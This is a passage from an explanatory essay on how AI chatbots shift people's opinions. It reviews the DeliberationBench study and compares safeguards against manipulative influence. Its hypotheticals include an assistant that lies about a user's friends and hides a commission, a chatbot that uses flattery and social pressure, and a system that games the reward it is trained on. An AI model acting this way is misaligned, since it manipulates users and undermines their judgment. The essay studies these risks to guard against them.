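### Deliberative polls as a standard

The tutor example suggests a way to test influence without first agreeing on what people should want. Researchers can compare an AI system's influence with that of a process people already accept as a fair way to change minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard, because participants hear balanced information and opposing views before they give their final opinions.

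A preregistered experiment used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics. Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the others were about taxes, benefits, climate, energy and voting. Each of the 4,088 American participants gave their opinions on the proposals in one topic, talked to one of six language models, and gave their opinions again. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, each came from a different company.

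Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest chatted about travel as a control group. The control mattered because talking to any chatbot might change people's views on chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people in them said their views had changed.

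For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). In the control group, neither association was significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). They conclude that discussing the topic caused the similar shifts. This is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be stronger evidence.

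Other results were less like deliberation.

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | -0.13 | +0.11 on politics, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | -0.31 | +0.03 |

The spread of opinions increased significantly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused the increase. It is safer to conclude that the conversations, unlike the polls, did not bring opinions closer together. The gap between the parties did not change significantly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than political opponents would, though they did not test this explanation.

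The six models influenced opinions in much the same way, but participants rated them quite differently. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A developer therefore couldn't use such ratings to judge how much a model was influencing people, or in which direction.

### Why a similar direction is not enough

Very different changes in individual opinions can produce the same shift in the average. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. After a deliberative poll, they rate it 4, 5, 7 and 8. After talking to a chatbot, they rate it 2, 4, 8 and 10. The average rises to 6 in both cases. In the poll, the two opponents softened after hearing the other side. With the chatbot, the opponents didn't move and the supporters became more enthusiastic.

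Even if each person's views changed by the same amount in both settings, the causes might differ. People in a poll might support a carbon target because an expert answered their objection, while chatbot users might support it because the chatbot kept repeating that sensible people do. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that language models may change beliefs in very different ways. The persona experiments give similar reason for caution, since briefings about pasta and chess changed the personas' political answers.

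This is one reason Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to do well on their benchmark. Another is that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would. If it corrected an error in a poll's briefing materials, opinions might move in the opposite direction from those in the poll, and the benchmark would count this against the model. The poll results give a known direction for each proposal, so rewarding a model for matching them would also teach it to push people in those directions by any means that worked.

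Deliberative polls have limits as a standard. Experts have to decide what goes into a poll's briefing, and the information can become outdated, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the data come from the United States, and people from other political traditions may not see deliberative polls as the best model of legitimate influence. The benchmark is most useful as a warning system. If a model moves people in the opposite direction from a poll, especially if this benefits the company that made it, someone should read the conversations and find out why.

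### How persuasive AI systems can be

The shifts in DeliberationBench were modest compared with those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed models to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues kept their models close to their default state, so their results may not apply to a chatbot that a campaign or company has told to persuade people.

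The fact that an AI system persuaded someone doesn't show whether they had good reasons to change their mind. Someone might give to a charity because she has learned how much good it does, or because the system identified what makes her feel guilty. AI persuasion can also correct mistakes. Hewitt and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) on durably reducing belief in conspiracies through dialogues with AI, the reverse of what happened to Bob.

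### Comparing safeguards

Designers could add several safeguards to a system that helps people reflect. They protect against different kinds of influence.

**Disclosure** means telling Ana what the assistant is trying to achieve, who pays for it, and that its suggestions may change what she wants. This helps most with hidden motives. If she knew the assistant earned a commission from the plant game, she might discount its praise. But knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working. For example, companies still find it worthwhile to buy advertisements, even though people can usually recognize them.

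With **opposing arguments**, Ana would hear the best case for keeping her garden before she gives it up. This method borrows a central feature of deliberative polls and helps against one-sided information. The assistant could choose a weak argument for the other side, so a friend or an independent system should supply it. Opposing arguments also help less when the influence didn't come from an argument, as when a game praises Ana every time she opens it, because there is nothing to rebut.

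**Delay before acting** protects people from influences that wear off. Ana could wait a month before giving up her plot, and could still change her mind during that time. But if the assistant talks to her every day of that month, the delay gives it more time to influence her, so she needs at least part of the month without it. Delay can also do harm when a decision is urgent, so it makes most sense for choices that are important and hard to reverse.

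**Later endorsement** means asking Ana in a year whether she is glad she changed. This can reveal regret, but on its own it has the same problem as final reward. A better test would first show her a record of how the assistant had influenced her. Ana the cellist probably wouldn't mind reading that it had played her some music and found her a teacher, but Ana the game player might well want her garden back after reading that it had lied about her friends. If she still approves after reading a full account of how she came to change, that is much better evidence than a 9 she gives without knowing how it happened.

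Even this test could fail with Bob, who might learn exactly how the system had converted him and thank it. Asking people beforehand which methods of persuasion they accept helps, because Bob would have objected before his conversion. The case for a change is therefore most convincing when the earlier self accepted the method and the later self, knowing what happened, endorses the result. Requiring both would still permit the cello, which ParetoUD forbids, because earlier Ana would only have to accept the method, not the outcome. Developers should keep these answers out of the system's reward, or the system would have a reason to influence the answers too.

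A trial could measure how well each safeguard works. Researchers would give people a low-stakes choice, such as which free course to take, and randomly assign them to a chatbot that gives accurate, relevant information or one that uses flattery and social pressure. They would explain the deception afterwards. Suppose each chatbot raises the share of people who choose a particular course by 10 percentage points. If a week's delay cuts the effect of flattery to 2 points and the effect of information only to 8, the delay separates the two fairly well. If it cuts both to 5, the delay has made people harder to influence without helping them tell good reasons from bad ones.
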